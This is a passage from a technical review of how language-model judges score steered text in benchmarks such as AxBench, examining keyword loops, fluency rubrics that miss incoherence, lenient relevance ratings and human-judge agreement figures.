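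The paper gives no separate agreement figures for these 300 outputs, although they matter most for judging steering. Overall agreement on fluency was 84.5%, so if the judge matched the authors' scores on 90% of the other outputs, it would have matched them on only 68% of the visibly steered ones. The judge could instead have done better on the steered texts than on the rest, since text that endlessly repeats itself about carrots is easy to recognise as broken.

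The limits on the average error are looser for this part of the sample, too. If all the fluency disagreement fell on the 300 steered outputs, the average gap there would be about two thirds of a point instead of 0.17. That is unlikely, but a comparison between steering and prompting depends on these outputs, and pooled figures can't rule out a sizeable error on them. Separate rows for each method would show how large the error is and would require no new human ratings.

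Yang and colleagues name the methods and the layer used in the AxBench check but not the steering factors. If the outputs came from the whole range of factors, the human raters will have seen many badly broken texts, and agreement would be easier to reach because both the judge and the raters can recognize gibberish. The raters will have seen few such texts if each method ran at its best factor.

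### Concepts that anyone can check

The highest figure in the table of studies, the kappa of 0.87 for Xu and colleagues, may be partly due to the concepts tested. SteerEval has 72 concepts, covering personality, sentiment and features of language, at three levels of detail. For example, the model should sound enthusiastic at the broadest level, show this through celebratory emphasis at the second, and use the word "hooray" at the third. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each output from 0 to 4.

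People have little room to disagree about whether a text contains "hooray". The methods also differ widely at this level. On the sentiment concepts with Gemma-2-9B, plain prompting had an average concept score of 2.57, while the vector made by subtraction scored 0.07. If the 432 outputs came from all three levels, many will have clearly belonged at one end of the scale or the other. Such a sample raises the disagreement expected by chance, and therefore kappa, just as the mixture of carrot stories and plain stories did. A high figure across all levels is weak evidence of how well the judge rates enthusiasm in general, where people might differ.

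Xu and colleagues warn that judges can be biased and sensitive to prompting, that they may score fine-grained targets too generously or too harshly, and that readers should treat the scores as approximate. Their human check covered only the concept score. The benchmark's main results use the harmonic mean of the concept, fluency and instruction relevance scores, so two of the three ratings behind each combined score were not checked against human ratings.

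### One annotator and several judges

*MetaSteer* reports an intraclass correlation of about 0.70 over 50 outputs. This suggests fairly good agreement, though with a sample this small the true value could plausibly lie between roughly 0.5 and 0.8. Intraclass correlation resembles Pearson correlation, but some versions also penalise a constant difference between the raters, which Pearson correlation ignores.

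The larger problem is that only one person rated the texts, so it is unknown how closely two people would have agreed on them. Agreement of 0.70 between two people would mean the judge did as well as anyone could ask, while 0.90 would mean it made many errors of its own. With only one annotator, it is also impossible to tell the judge's mistakes from that person's rating habits.

*MetaSteer* also had several language models judge selected outputs and found strong agreement among them. This suggests that the scores don't depend much on the choice of judge. It is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because language models learn from similar text and may make the same mistakes. For example, the judges would agree if they all overlooked nonsense in a well-written paragraph.

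### Raters who follow the judge's rubric

Most of these comparisons depend on very few raters, and in the largest one the raters were the study's own authors. They didn't know where each text came from, which removes the most obvious source of bias, but they knew the rubrics well and had presumably read a lot of steered text before. Outside raters, like the 23 people Xenos and colleagues recruited, are less common.

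The instructions given to raters matter at least as much. Macocco and colleagues rated the text themselves, using the judge's own instructions. This is the right way to test whether the judge applies the rubric as a person would, but it can't show whether the rubric measures the right thing, because people who follow the rubric will also ignore whatever it excludes.

The AxBench answer about natural selection read like a company newsletter. A person using the same rubrics would probably give it the same fluency and relevance scores as the judge did, and neither set of scores would show that the explanation makes no sense.

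## Concept ratings and repeated keywords

The carrot loop in the opening example contains the word "carrot" 11 times in 25 words, while the carrot story contains it once. The concept judge is not given the instruction and has to ignore grammar and coherence, which account for most of the loop's problems. It therefore has little basis for rating the loop below the story.

If judges do give full marks for repetition, the error favours strong steering, because loops become more common as steering strength rises. A judge that looks for a concept's name can also make the opposite error and miss text that expresses the concept without naming it.

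### Natural integration without grammar

Wu and colleagues tell the judge to ignore grammar and coherence but reserve a 2 for "stronger and more natural integration", so the loop's score depends on which instruction carries more weight. A judge that gives priority to ignoring coherence will give the loop a 2, since the carrot is very obvious, while one that gives priority to the definition of a 2 will give it a 1, and both readings are consistent with the prompt.

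One of the AxBench sample outputs suggests that the judge sometimes applies the stricter reading. The string of pronouns and stray commas that included "a good time" and "our friends" got a 1 for the concept of enjoyable experiences. The well-written prompted answer about birds' beaks also got a 1, so the concept score alone could not distinguish it from the gibberish.

Yang and colleagues, whose judges follow the AxBench prompts, summarize the three concept levels as no, partial and clear expression, without mentioning naturalness. A rubric worded that way would remove the contradiction, but it would also remove the only reason not to give the loop a 2. Measuring how much difference the wording makes would require running both versions on the same outputs.

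### What the similarity measure picks up

Macocco and colleagues, who kept the natural-integration wording, noticed loops among their high-scoring outputs. They found that the similarity between the outputs for each concept predicted the concept score very well. Part of this link is unavoidable, because texts about carrots resemble each other. After reading the outputs, they attributed some of it to models repeating the concept over and over, which produced both high concept scores and near-identical outputs. They don't give the concept score of any particular loop. For the one that begins "If you are a carrot", they report only that its fluency score was very low.

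Their other evidence is a 0.97 correlation between average concept scores and the automatic measure of similarity to the concept word. Five examples show what affects that measure.

| Text | Similarity to "carrot" |
|---|---|
| A sentence about London's population | −0.001 |
| A young rabbit dreams of the sun | 0.224 |
| A short passage on carrots and vitamin A | 0.542 |
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated | 0.600 |
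| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 0.699 |

The loop scores higher than the informative passage and well above 0.39, the average for outputs the judge rated 2. But the rabbit sentence also gets some credit, although it doesn't contain the word "carrot". The measure evidently reflects closeness of topic rather than word count. Since the judge's averages track the measure so closely, its ratings probably depend on topic too.

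The correlation doesn't show that the judge counts keywords or that it rates loops too highly. The 48 averages cover models ranging from unsteered ones, which rarely mention the concept, to fine-tuned ones, which mention it constantly. A careful human reader would rank them in much the same order as the judge, and a script that counted the word "carrot" might too. The 55 outputs on which the judge and the human raters differed by two points would be more informative, since any loops that the judge rated 2 and people rated 0 would be among them.

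### Broken text with nearly full marks

Stronger evidence comes from *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can find the sparse-autoencoder feature that best represents a given concept. To measure how well a feature steers, the researchers used it to steer Gemma-2-9B-it on 20 prompts and had GPT-4o rate the answers in two passes. For each prompt, the judge received three answers in shuffled order: one without steering, one steered with the feature, and one steered in a random direction. It rated how strongly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 4, and in the same reply marked whether the answer was degenerate, defined in the prompt as broken, severely repetitive, incoherent or unusably truncated.

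Two features competed to represent the concept of real estate listings.

| Feature | Concept effect (maximum 1) | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 84434 | 0.944 | 52.5% |
| 17219 | 0.900 | 32.5% |

The concept effect is the average rating of the steered answers, minus the higher of the two control averages, divided by 4. With an effect of 0.944, feature 84434's answers must have averaged at least 0.944 × 4 = 3.78. Even if every sound answer got a 4, the degenerate ones must have averaged at least

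(3.78 − 0.475 × 4) / 0.525 ≈ 3.6

out of 4. The judge was calling texts broken and giving them nearly full marks for the concept in the same reply.

This is only one concept, and some of the answers may have included real details about rooms and rent before they fell apart. Others may have been cut short rather than stuck in a loop. GPT-4o was also not necessarily wrong, because Tan and colleagues define a 4 as "dominant and repeated target content". Under that rubric, repetition helps raise a text from a 3 to a 4, and the carrot loop would clearly be a 4.

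Text damaged by steering seems to get a high concept score only when it is also on topic. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B-it, a steering method called StepODESteer lowered the fluency score by 0.33 points but raised the concept score by only 0.06.

### Concepts that a text never names

In the invented sentence "She pulled it up by its feathery top, wiped off the soil and bit through the orange root with a snap," most readers would recognise a carrot, but a judge that searches for the word "carrot" would not find it.

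For AxBench, Wu and colleagues told the language model that wrote their training examples to avoid copying words from the concept's definition where possible. Steering methods trained on these examples therefore learn, to some extent, to express a concept without naming it. The template for the prompting baseline has no such restriction. If the judge missed unnamed concepts, it would probably underrate those steering methods compared with prompting.

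Some rubrics address the problem explicitly. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a model with thousands of labelled concepts in its architecture and used another model, Mistral Small 3.1, to judge how well it could be steered. They tell the judge to go by meaning and note that a text may express a concept without using the exact words of its label. They also give the judge a description of the concept along with the label. However, they reserve a score of 2 for strong evidence, such as several explicit details, and give indirect evidence a 1, so the sentence about the orange root might get either score.

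Tan and colleagues give the judge a list of clues for each concept. For cats, purring, whiskers and litter boxes count as strong evidence even if the word "cat" never appears, but "elegant" or "independent" is not enough by itself. For Portuguese, most of the answer must be connected, grammatical Portuguese, so a few scattered words don't count. These lists help the judge avoid missing a concept that is never named or giving credit for a few related words, but someone has to write one for every concept. That is manageable for the 17 concepts in their benchmark but much harder for the 500 in AxBench.

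Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, take almost the opposite approach. They study broad categories such as animals, countries and years, and have the judge give a 2 whenever a related word appears in its ordinary sense. Even a loosely related word counts, such as "annual" for years or "road" for vehicles. A related word used in another sense gets a 1, as when "Jaguar" means the car and the category is animals. A text with no related word gets a 0, so a story set beneath the Eiffel Tower could score 0 for countries if it never named France or used a word such as "border". This definition works for testing whether a model mentions any member of a category, but it would work poorly for a mood or a writing style.

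The table applies each rubric as literally as possible.

| Work | Requirement for the top score | Concept present but never named | Carrot loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Full and natural integration | Not specified | 1 or 2 out of 2 |
| Madsen and colleagues | Strong evidence | Accepted, but a 1 if indirect | 1 or 2 out of 2 |
| Tan and colleagues | Dominant and repeated content | 2 if implicit, 3 with several specific clues | 4 out of 4 |
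| Appapogu and colleagues | A related word in its ordinary sense | 0 | 2 out of 2 |

### The missing test

None of these studies reports a controlled test in which a judge rates bare keywords, word lists, padded text, or texts that express a concept without naming it. It is therefore unknown how often judges overrate steered text because it contains keywords, or underrate it because it doesn't name the concept. A suitable test would use short texts for which the possible explanations of a judge's ratings predict different scores.

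| Test text | If the judge counts the word | If it follows the topic | If it requires natural use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carrot" 25 times | High | High | Low |
| "Peel, soil, orange, root, soup" | Low | High | Low |
| The plain story with "carrot" inserted five times | High | Middling | Low |
| The sentence about the orange root | Low | High | High |
| An article on carrot-and-stick diplomacy | High | Low | Low |

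The third row could have versions with one, two, five and ten insertions. If the score rises with the number of insertions while the rest of the story stays the same, the judge is rewarding repetition. The test should also include real loops from steered models, in case invented ones are easier to recognise.

People would need to rate the same texts. One group would use the judge's rubric, to show whether the judge applies it as people do. Another group would rate how well each text works the concept in, without using the rubric, to show whether the rubric itself is at fault. With 50 concepts and seven texts for each, each person would rate 350 texts, which would take about three hours at half a minute per text.

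Wu and colleagues have already produced some of the material. To test how well various methods detect a concept inside a model, they generated texts that use a word related to the concept, but in an unrelated sense. Their appendix also has a prompt for inserting words about a concept into the middle of an existing text, even if this makes the text less coherent.

The agents in Tan and colleagues' benchmark tested features the same way. One agent had a candidate feature for cats that responded with a strength of 33 to a sentence about a cat on a windowsill. It then tried "Copycat killer", which produced a response of 44, and "Catalytic converter", which produced 25. The feature was responding to the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it. Similar controls would show whether a judge also responds to a word's letters rather than to the concept.

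### Flagging broken text and counting instances

Tan and colleagues mark degenerate text separately, which makes the problem visible in their results. This doesn't correct the scores, because the concept effect doesn't include the mark. Feature 84434 still ranks above feature 17219, even though 84434 produced far more degenerate text.

Counting every degenerate answer as a 0 for the concept would reverse that order. Only 47.5% of the answers from 84434 were sound, so its concept effect could be at most 0.475. Even if every degenerate answer from 17219 had received a 4, its effect would fall by only 0.325, to 0.575.

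The flag's reliability depends on how well the method detects broken text. Before the final test, Tan and colleagues chose each feature's steering strength on five trial prompts and required all five outputs to be coherent and free of loops. In the final test, the judge marked more than half of the answers from feature 84434 as degenerate. If half of all outputs were broken at that strength, five clean ones in a row would be very unlikely, so the first check was probably more lenient than the judge.

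Appapogu and colleagues found that adding a steering vector in the usual way often made a model repeat the same few members of a category from one output to the next. If every answer mentioned a lion, each could get full marks for animals even though the model had shown very little of the concept. They therefore have the judge list the animals named across all the outputs, and they calculate how evenly the mentions are spread over different animals and over groups such as mammals and birds. This gives a diversity score from 0 to 2.

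On Gemma-3-1B, prompting and the ordinary subtraction vector had similar concept scores, 0.67 and 0.63, but prompting had a lower diversity score, 0.90 against 1.42. Surprisingly, repeating the same few examples was more of a problem for prompting than for steering, at least on this small model.

A diversity score can't detect a loop within a single output. If each output repeated the name of a different animal, the set would still score as diverse. The extraction step is also designed as a keyword search, so the judge has to list "Python" as a snake even when the text is about programming. The method works only for concepts that have members, since there is no obvious way to count distinct instances of "carrot" or of an enthusiastic tone.

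### When the fluency score catches the loop

Wu and colleagues' combined score addresses much of the problem with repeated keywords, because a 0 on any rating makes the total 0. If the fluency judge gives a repetitive loop a 0, the text scores 0 overall, however high its concept rating.

This works only if the fluency judge gives the loop a 0. If the loop got a 1 for fluency, a 1 for instruction relevance and a 2 for concept, its combined score would be 1.2, the same as for the meadow at sunset in the AxBench examples. Appapogu and colleagues instruct their fluency judge to give a 0 for pathological repetition or for three or more disconnected keywords of the same type, and not to excuse either as a literary style.

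Evaluators also have to combine the three ratings for each output before averaging across outputs. Suppose half of a method's outputs just repeat "carrot", and are rated 2 for concept presence and 0 for fluency and instruction relevance. The other half are plain stories, rated 0 for concept presence and 2 for fluency and instruction relevance. The harmonic mean of the three ratings is 0 for every output, so the method's average score is 0. But if evaluators average each rating across outputs first, all three averages are 1, and so is their harmonic mean.

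Something similar seems to happen in Appapogu and colleagues' results. For the subtraction vector on Gemma-3-1B, they report a score of 0.41 for the three AxBench ratings combined and 1.04 with diversity included. Adding a diversity score of 1.42 to a harmonic mean of 0.41 could raise it only to about 0.50. The rest of the increase probably comes from combining average ratings, since diversity can be measured only across a whole set of outputs.

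Even on its own, the fluency score can help rule out keyword loops. A-PSR, the elaborate steering method in Yang and colleagues' comparison, gained 1.31 points on concept presence and lost 0.07 on fluency. Unless many other outputs became more fluent, at most about one in thirty can have dropped from a fluency score of 2 to 0. If the fluency judge is reliable, loops can't explain A-PSR's high concept score.

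Fluent padding is harder to catch. The prompting baseline in Appapogu and colleagues' study includes example answers for the language model to imitate. For the concept of countries, one example answers a question about the five-second rule for dropped food by saying that belief in the rule varies by country, "from Japan to Brazil". The sentence is grammatical, addresses the question and mentions countries, so it would probably get full marks on all three ratings, even if a reader found it forced. The inflated score would favour prompting. In the AxBench rubrics, only the demand for natural integration and the fluency rubric's mention of awkward phrasing cover such padding.

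## Fluency ratings and the incoherence they miss

Wu and colleagues rely on the fluency score to catch keyword loops, and repetition is the fault described most clearly in their rubric. Steering can also damage a text while leaving each sentence intact. A fluency judge may give such a text full marks, either because it misses the problem or because the problem isn't a fault under the rubric.

### Four kinds of damage

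The examples below are invented, and the last column applies the AxBench fluency rubric to each.

| Damage | Example | AxBench fluency rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Loops and broken words | "The carrot was a carrot was a car rot carrotcarrot was a" | Covered, deserves a 0 |
| Grammatical errors | "Marta have pull the carrot from frozen ground and she bring it at the kitchen." | Covered, probably deserves a 1 |
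| Sentences that do not follow from one another | "Marta pulled a carrot from the frozen ground. For this reason, ferries carry two captains. Her sister, however, preferred the morning paper." | Covered only as "awkward transitions" |
| Drift or contradiction | "Marta fed her only carrot to the neighbour's mule. That evening she made soup with it. The neighbour had never owned a mule." | Not mentioned |

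The rubric's treatment of contradictions depends on how the judge reads the instruction to disregard coherence with "any broader context". The phrase most naturally refers to text outside the output, such as the user's instruction. On that reading, the rubric neither lists contradictions within the output as a fault nor excludes them. However, the prompt defines each score for "the sentence", even when the output has several paragraphs. A judge that takes this literally could rate each sentence separately, treating the rest of the passage as the broader context, and would then give the story about the mule a 2.

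Real steered text contains this kind of damage. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steered models to produce texts that differ in one feature, so that social scientists could test how readers respond to it. In one example, a resident asks a city council to ban leaf blowers because of air quality. Qwen2.5-7B, strongly steered with a feature for insults, replied by accusing the resident of promoting "environmental obscurity" and of hiding behind a "leaf blower" fiasco. The reply is mostly grammatical, but the accusation is hard to make out.

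Another of their examples is much smoother. The input is a political advertisement that praises a governor for raising school standards and expanding health care. Gemma-2-9B, steered with a feature for Marxism, wrote a well-formed response that ended by supporting the candidate's "fight against capitalism". The advertisement doesn't mention capitalism. A judge that reads only the response can't detect this mismatch, so it would have no basis for lowering its rating.

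### Rubrics for fluency and rubrics for coherence

Some later studies keep the AxBench approach. Yang and colleagues use 15 metrics, but only the AxBench fluency prompt measures language quality. The small fluency loss they found for A-PSR is therefore weak evidence that the steered text makes sense from one sentence to the next.

Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, narrowed the rating further when they adapted the AxBench prompts to check their steering vectors. Their judge scores only "surface fluency". To get a 2, a text must be free of pathological repetition, but it can end mid-sentence, which removes one source of unfair deductions. The judge rates relevance by whether the response attempts the task, regardless of the quality of the answer. The contradictory story about the mule could therefore get full marks for concept, fluency and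 relevance.

Madsen and colleagues include coherence in their rubric, combining it with fluency and readability in one score for text quality. The judge sees the opening the model had to continue but rates only the continuation. Awkward phrasing, jumps or mild repetition reduce the score to 1. Incoherence, severe repetition or a failure to connect with the opening reduces it to 0. The combined score covers more of the damage, but a low average does not show whether the text was repetitive, ungrammatical or disconnected.

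Feldman and colleagues give the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the original input and ask it to check the response for failures and score it from 0 to 3. A response scores 0 if a human could not have written it in that context. Examples include loops of three or more repetitions, gibberish, sudden changes of language or script, and broken word boundaries. A response scores 1 if it is readable but severely degraded, which includes text that is "repetitive in thought" or strays far from the subject. The rubric is less precise about mild incoherence than about badly broken text, because people also contradict themselves and lose track of their point.

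Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit coherence scale in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, a study of how much trial and error it takes to find a good layer and strength for a single steering vector. Their judge sees the question and rates the answer from 0 to 100. A score of 0 means the text isn't valid English, 50 means the model is rambling or a bit confused, and 100 means it clearly understood the question and shows no hallucinations or other signs of confusion.

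Under the same prompt, the judge must also ignore whether the answer is correct or logical. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on hallucinations, since a hallucination is a false statement the model presents as fact. It is also unclear how the judge should rate contradictions, because a story in which Marta cooks a carrot she has already given away could count as confused or as merely illogical.

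| Work | Scale | What the judge sees besides the output | Disconnected sentences | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0–2 | Nothing | Only as awkward transitions | Not mentioned |
| Cowley and colleagues | 0–2 | The prompt | Outside surface fluency | Outside surface fluency |
| Madsen and colleagues | 0–2 | The opening | Counted as jumps or incoherence | Only as incoherence |
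| Feldman and colleagues | 0–3 | The original input | Counted if nonsensical or badly degraded | The prompt asks for logical consistency |
| Robertson and colleagues | 0–100 | The question | Counted as rambling or confusion | Unclear |

Showing the judge the question helps it notice drift, but it also brings relevance into the coherence score. Robertson and colleagues initially scored relevance separately, but dropped that score because it was highly correlated with coherence at the settings their search selected and the extra call did not change how the settings ranked. The correlation is probably partly real, since a model that can't form sentences can't answer a question either, but it also comes partly from the wording, because an answer that ignores the question is little evidence that the model understood it.

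### Fluency and lexical variety

To find out what affects fluency ratings in practice, Macocco and colleagues compared their judge's scores with several automatic measures. The scores most closely matched the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The carrot loop from the opening example uses 6 different words out of 25, for a ratio of 0.24. The carrot story uses 39 out of 50, for a ratio of 0.78.

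The Spearman correlation between this ratio and the fluency score was 0.81, compared with zero for perplexity, so the judge may mainly detect repetition and give a 2 to everything else.

If the judge only detected repetition, it would give high scores to many broken texts. Putting the 50 words of the carrot story in random order would leave its type-token ratio at 0.78, so the judge would rate the scrambled version as highly as the original. The AxBench judge does not seem to work this way. It gave a fluency score of 0 to the gibberish among the natural selection examples, where the main fault was disorder. However, this is a single output, and the AxBench judge was GPT-4o-mini, whereas Macocco and colleagues used OLMo2-32B.

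The correlation can't show whether the judge detects only repetition or other fluency problems too. When steering was effective in this study, fluency fell sharply, and Macocco and colleagues attribute the loss "at least partially" to repetition within the outputs. In such a sample, the outputs with the least varied vocabulary are also the ones a careful reader would find least fluent, so either kind of judge would produce a high correlation. The judge's agreement with human raters on fluency doesn't settle this either, because the raters read the same kind of text.

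The correlation may also partly reflect differences between models. Half of the 48 averages used to calculate it are for the instruction-tuned models, whose outputs were consistently fluent and tended to be shorter, with a more varied vocabulary. Short texts have a higher type-token ratio anyway, because common words such as "the" repeat less often. The correlation would therefore be positive even if the judge's ratings depended little on variety within each kind of model.

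The useful cases would be outputs with a varied vocabulary and some other serious fault, such as a string of unrelated but well-formed sentences. If the judge gave these a 2 and people reading for sense gave them a 0, the narrow reading would be right, at least in practice. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the type-token ratio would be sensitive enough for future steering methods, which may damage fluency in subtler ways than repeating the target concept. The same doubt applies to a judge that researchers have checked mainly on repetitive text.

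Macocco and colleagues limited their outputs to 100 tokens, but they also checked longer text and report that the relative changes in their measures were negligible at 300 tokens. This is some evidence that steered text doesn't become incoherent soon after the cut-off, but weaker evidence about drift and contradiction, which need longer text to develop. A fluency score that doesn't cover these problems wouldn't change if they appeared.

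### Mild damage is harder to rate

*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) provides direct evidence on how well a judge rates less obvious damage. The study steered diffusion language models, which start from masked text and refine all positions in parallel over many steps instead of writing left to right. On 100 outputs, the judge's fluency score matched the human consensus 73% of the time, but only 55% of the time at the middle score.

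The lower figure is based on only some of the 100 outputs, and a diffusion model may break down differently from an ordinary one. Still, the pattern is unsurprising, because most readers can recognise a loop or a clean paragraph, while a passage with two clumsy sentences and an odd transition could reasonably get either of two scores.

This matters because researchers usually compare methods at the setting with the best combined score, where any damage to the text is likely to be mild. The comparison therefore depends on the scores that the judge assigns least reliably.

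Judges are fairly consistent when they rate the same text again. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), which used steering to make Gemma-2-2B less toxic, had GPT-4o-mini rate the same 250 outputs three times using a close copy of the AxBench fluency prompt. The scores matched 87.6% of the time, and the average quadratic weighted kappa between rounds was 0.77. So random variation accounts for some errors but probably not most.

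### Planting errors on purpose

A more direct way to learn what a judge misses is to add one known error to a sound text and check whether the score falls. Nobody has to decide afterwards what was wrong with the text. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, a difference in score beyond the judge's usual variation must come from the error.

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues tested five language models as judges on 2,400 answers that they had deliberately damaged with 22 kinds of error, some of which affected the coherence of long-form writing. On average, the judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases. The test used ordinary chatbot answers and models that are now more than two years old, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how a current judge would handle steered text.

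The carrot story could be adapted to test judges of steered text. One copy would have its sentences reordered, another would end with the statement that Marta had no neighbour, and a third would switch halfway through to advice on storing vegetables. Two more copies, one with a grammatical error and one with a short loop of repeated text, would show whether the judge at least penalises the faults that every rubric covers.

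The rubric determines which results count as mistakes. A judge that still gives a 2 to the story with the missing neighbour has arguably done what Wu and colleagues asked in the AxBench fluency prompt, but the same score would be harder to defend under the text-quality prompt by Madsen and colleagues. Running both prompts on the same pairs would therefore separate the judge's errors from the rubric's omissions. If the score fell only under the text-quality prompt, that would mean the judge can detect the problem but the AxBench wording keeps it from counting.

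One weakness of planted errors is that a tester usually changes a single detail in an otherwise good text, whereas steering can damage a whole passage. The reply about the leaf blowers, for example, can't be fixed by correcting one sentence. A closer test would start with real steered outputs and have people repair them with as few changes as possible. If the judge rated the repaired version no higher than the original, it would have missed the problems the editor saw.

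### Coherent answers with low coherence scores

A judge can also make the opposite error and give a coherent text a low fluency rating because of some other quality. Wu and colleagues use separate prompts, but these can't fully prevent this error because the judge still reads the whole text, including its tone and attitude.

Robertson and colleagues report figures that suggest such leakage, although they weren't testing for it. They prompted Gemma 3 27B to express each of 20 traits, using five prompts and 100 questions per trait, and had Gemma 3 12B rate the answers. They didn't steer the model, so its text should have been mostly well formed. The table shows the average scores out of 100 for seven of the traits.

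| Trait | Concept score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 94.6 | 91.7 |
| Hallucinating | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Evil | 92.6 | 78.7 |
| Numerical | 94.8 | 71.5 |
| Sycophantic | 95.0 | 60.2 |
| Self-deprecating | 88.5 | 48.4 |
| Apathetic | 81.8 | 45.5 |

An apathetic answer to a question about cooking carrots might be "Boil it or don't. It's only a carrot." That is unhelpful but coherent, and the judge's instructions are to treat coherence as independent of other traits. The average coherence score of 45.5 is below the level labeled as rambling and a bit confused, so the judge may have deducted points for the attitude.

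The problem may lie more in the rubric than in the judge. The top of the scale requires an answer that shows the question was understood, and a model prompted to be apathetic may barely address the question. A self-deprecating model keeps expressing doubt about its own reasoning, which a judge could fairly take for confusion. Some of the prompted text may also have been bad, since Robertson and colleagues mention one degenerate completion made up of repetitive fragments. People would have to rate the same answers for coherence alone to show which explanation is right.

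The result for hallucination is just as odd. The prompt reserves a score of 100 for answers without hallucinations, yet answers written to contain them averaged 86.3, higher than the 81.4 for answers written to be humorous. Either the judge failed to detect the invented facts or it followed the prompt's later instruction to ignore correctness.

Prompted text's low coherence scores on certain traits can affect how it compares with steering. Robertson and colleagues average the two scores, so a method's overall score drops one point for every two points it loses on coherence. On this model, their best steering settings beat the average prompt by the most on the apathetic, self-deprecating, sycophantic and numerical traits (10.5, 7.8, 7.2 and 4.7 points). Prompted text also had its lowest coherence scores on these four traits.

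That comparison already favours steering, because it sets the best result of a search against the average of five prompts. Against the best of the five prompts, steering scores lower on the first two traits and leads by less than a point on the others. Leakage could add to steering's advantage. If a judge deducts coherence points for strong apathy, a search over steering strengths can select a milder version that avoids the deduction, while a fixed prompt that asks for strong apathy gets the full deduction.

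Feldman and colleagues tried to prevent this problem in their rubric. Because one of their features made models insulting, they told the judge to disregard profanity, aggression, sentiment and tone, and to score even a very derogatory response highly if it was grammatical and relevant. The instruction is sensible, but a similar one did not fully work for Robertson and colleagues. Their prompt gives "something a mean person might say" as an example of an answer that could score 100, yet the answers written to be evil averaged 13 points less than the professional ones.

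## Instruction-relevance ratings and their leniency

The instruction-relevance score is meant to detect steered answers that read smoothly but ignore the user. Some papers call it instruction following, a name that blurs three different questions: whether the text is on the topic of the instruction, whether it attempts the task, and whether it does the task well.

### On topic, attempted or done well

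The invented answers below respond to the AxBench instruction to explain natural selection, with enjoyable experiences as the target concept.

| Answer | On topic | Attempts an explanation | Gets it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sunshine, laughter and a picnic with friends make any day a gift." | No | No | No |
| "Natural selection is a thrilling idea, and Darwin's book about it is a joy to read on the beach." | Yes | No | No |
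| "Giraffes happily stretch their necks all day, and by natural selection their calves are born with longer ones." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Finches whose beaks suit the local seeds feast and raise more young, so by natural selection those beaks become common." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the AxBench prompt, the rating depends only on topic, so the last three answers all deserve a 2, even though only the last would be useful to a student who wanted to understand natural selection.

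Because the rating doesn't measure quality, very different models can get similar scores. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with a separate input channel for steering and used AxBench to compare it with ordinary models. When they steered by prompting, their fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B averaged 1.85 for instruction relevance and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 1.97. On the programming test HumanEval, the Pythia model solved 15% of the problems and Qwen solved 69%. Programming isn't the same as answering open-ended requests, but Qwen's answers were probably more than slightly better.

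Later studies ask judges different questions. Yang and colleagues describe their score as measuring whether a response "addresses" the instruction, but the prompt they print uses the AxBench wording about topic, so their results, like AxBench's, concern topic. Cowley and colleagues ask whether the response attempts the task. Macocco and colleagues kept the topic wording but added that a text deserves only a 1 if it is a comment on the instruction or a further specification of it "rather than a genuine answer".

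None of these rubrics covers how well the model did the task. Adding that might not help much, judging by evidence from outside steering. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy and had GPT-5.4 rate the answers from 0 to 2. Although the judge had the relevant policy text and three worked examples, its correctness ratings averaged 1.44, compared with 1.24 from people. Agreement between the judge and people, measured by linear weighted kappa, was only 0.14 for correctness, compared with 0.40 for whether the answers were grounded in the policy text.

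### Full marks for explaining the word

Macocco and colleagues' judge gave the maximum relevance score to 72% of outputs across all models and methods. They attribute this to a strong positive bias, but the percentage alone doesn't prove one. Half of their models were instruction-tuned and still followed the prompt very well under steering, so many of the top scores were probably deserved.

Their human ratings are better evidence. In 176 of the 1,188 outputs with both ratings, the judge gave the top score of 2 and the human rater gave a 1. If the judge gave a 2 to 72% of this sample too, or about 855 outputs, the human raters would have given a 1 to roughly one in five of those.

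Macocco and colleagues read the 176 outputs and found that most explained the word in the prompt instead of choosing an example and explaining that. Given the prompt "Explain a belief", one model wrote that a belief is "a deep, personal conviction or opinion" and went on to say what such convictions are often based on. It did not explain a particular belief, such as the belief that hard work pays off. Another model, asked to describe a sound, defined sound as the perception of vibration in air, water or solids.

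They report that agreement on relevance is close to agreement on the other ratings once this mismatch is accounted for. The counts support this, since the judge and the raters would match on 993 outputs if all 176 counted as agreement, compared with 992 for concept and 1,004 for fluency. This calculation is generous, because not all 176 fit the pattern and removing the most common disagreement would raise agreement on any rating. The published kappa of 0.456 includes these disagreements.

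Whether the judge is wrong in these cases depends on which part of the prompt takes priority. The raters and the judge had the same instructions, including the added sentence about texts that only specify the instruction further. The raters applied that sentence to the definition of belief and the judge didn't, which looks like a plain mistake. But the prompt also includes an instruction to focus solely on topic, and under that instruction the judge could be right, since a definition of belief is about belief.

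The instructions are also ambiguous. "Explain a belief" could mean "explain what a belief is", though few people would phrase it that way. The raters were the study's authors, who knew what they meant by the instructions. People who had never seen the study might accept more of the definitions.

I expect a careful reader of that rubric would give the definition a 1, so the judge was probably too lenient. Under the original AxBench rubric, which lacks the added sentence, a 2 would be correct. The pattern should also be rarer on AxBench, because an instruction to explain natural selection already specifies the topic. The 176 cases are therefore weak evidence about how often the AxBench judge is too lenient.

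### A second sign of leniency

Castillo and colleagues found a similar tendency with different texts and raters. They compared 150 human relevance ratings with the judge's ratings of the same responses.

| Human rating | Judge gave 0 | Judge gave 1 | Judge gave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 18 | 37 |
| 2 | 0 | 13 | 60 |

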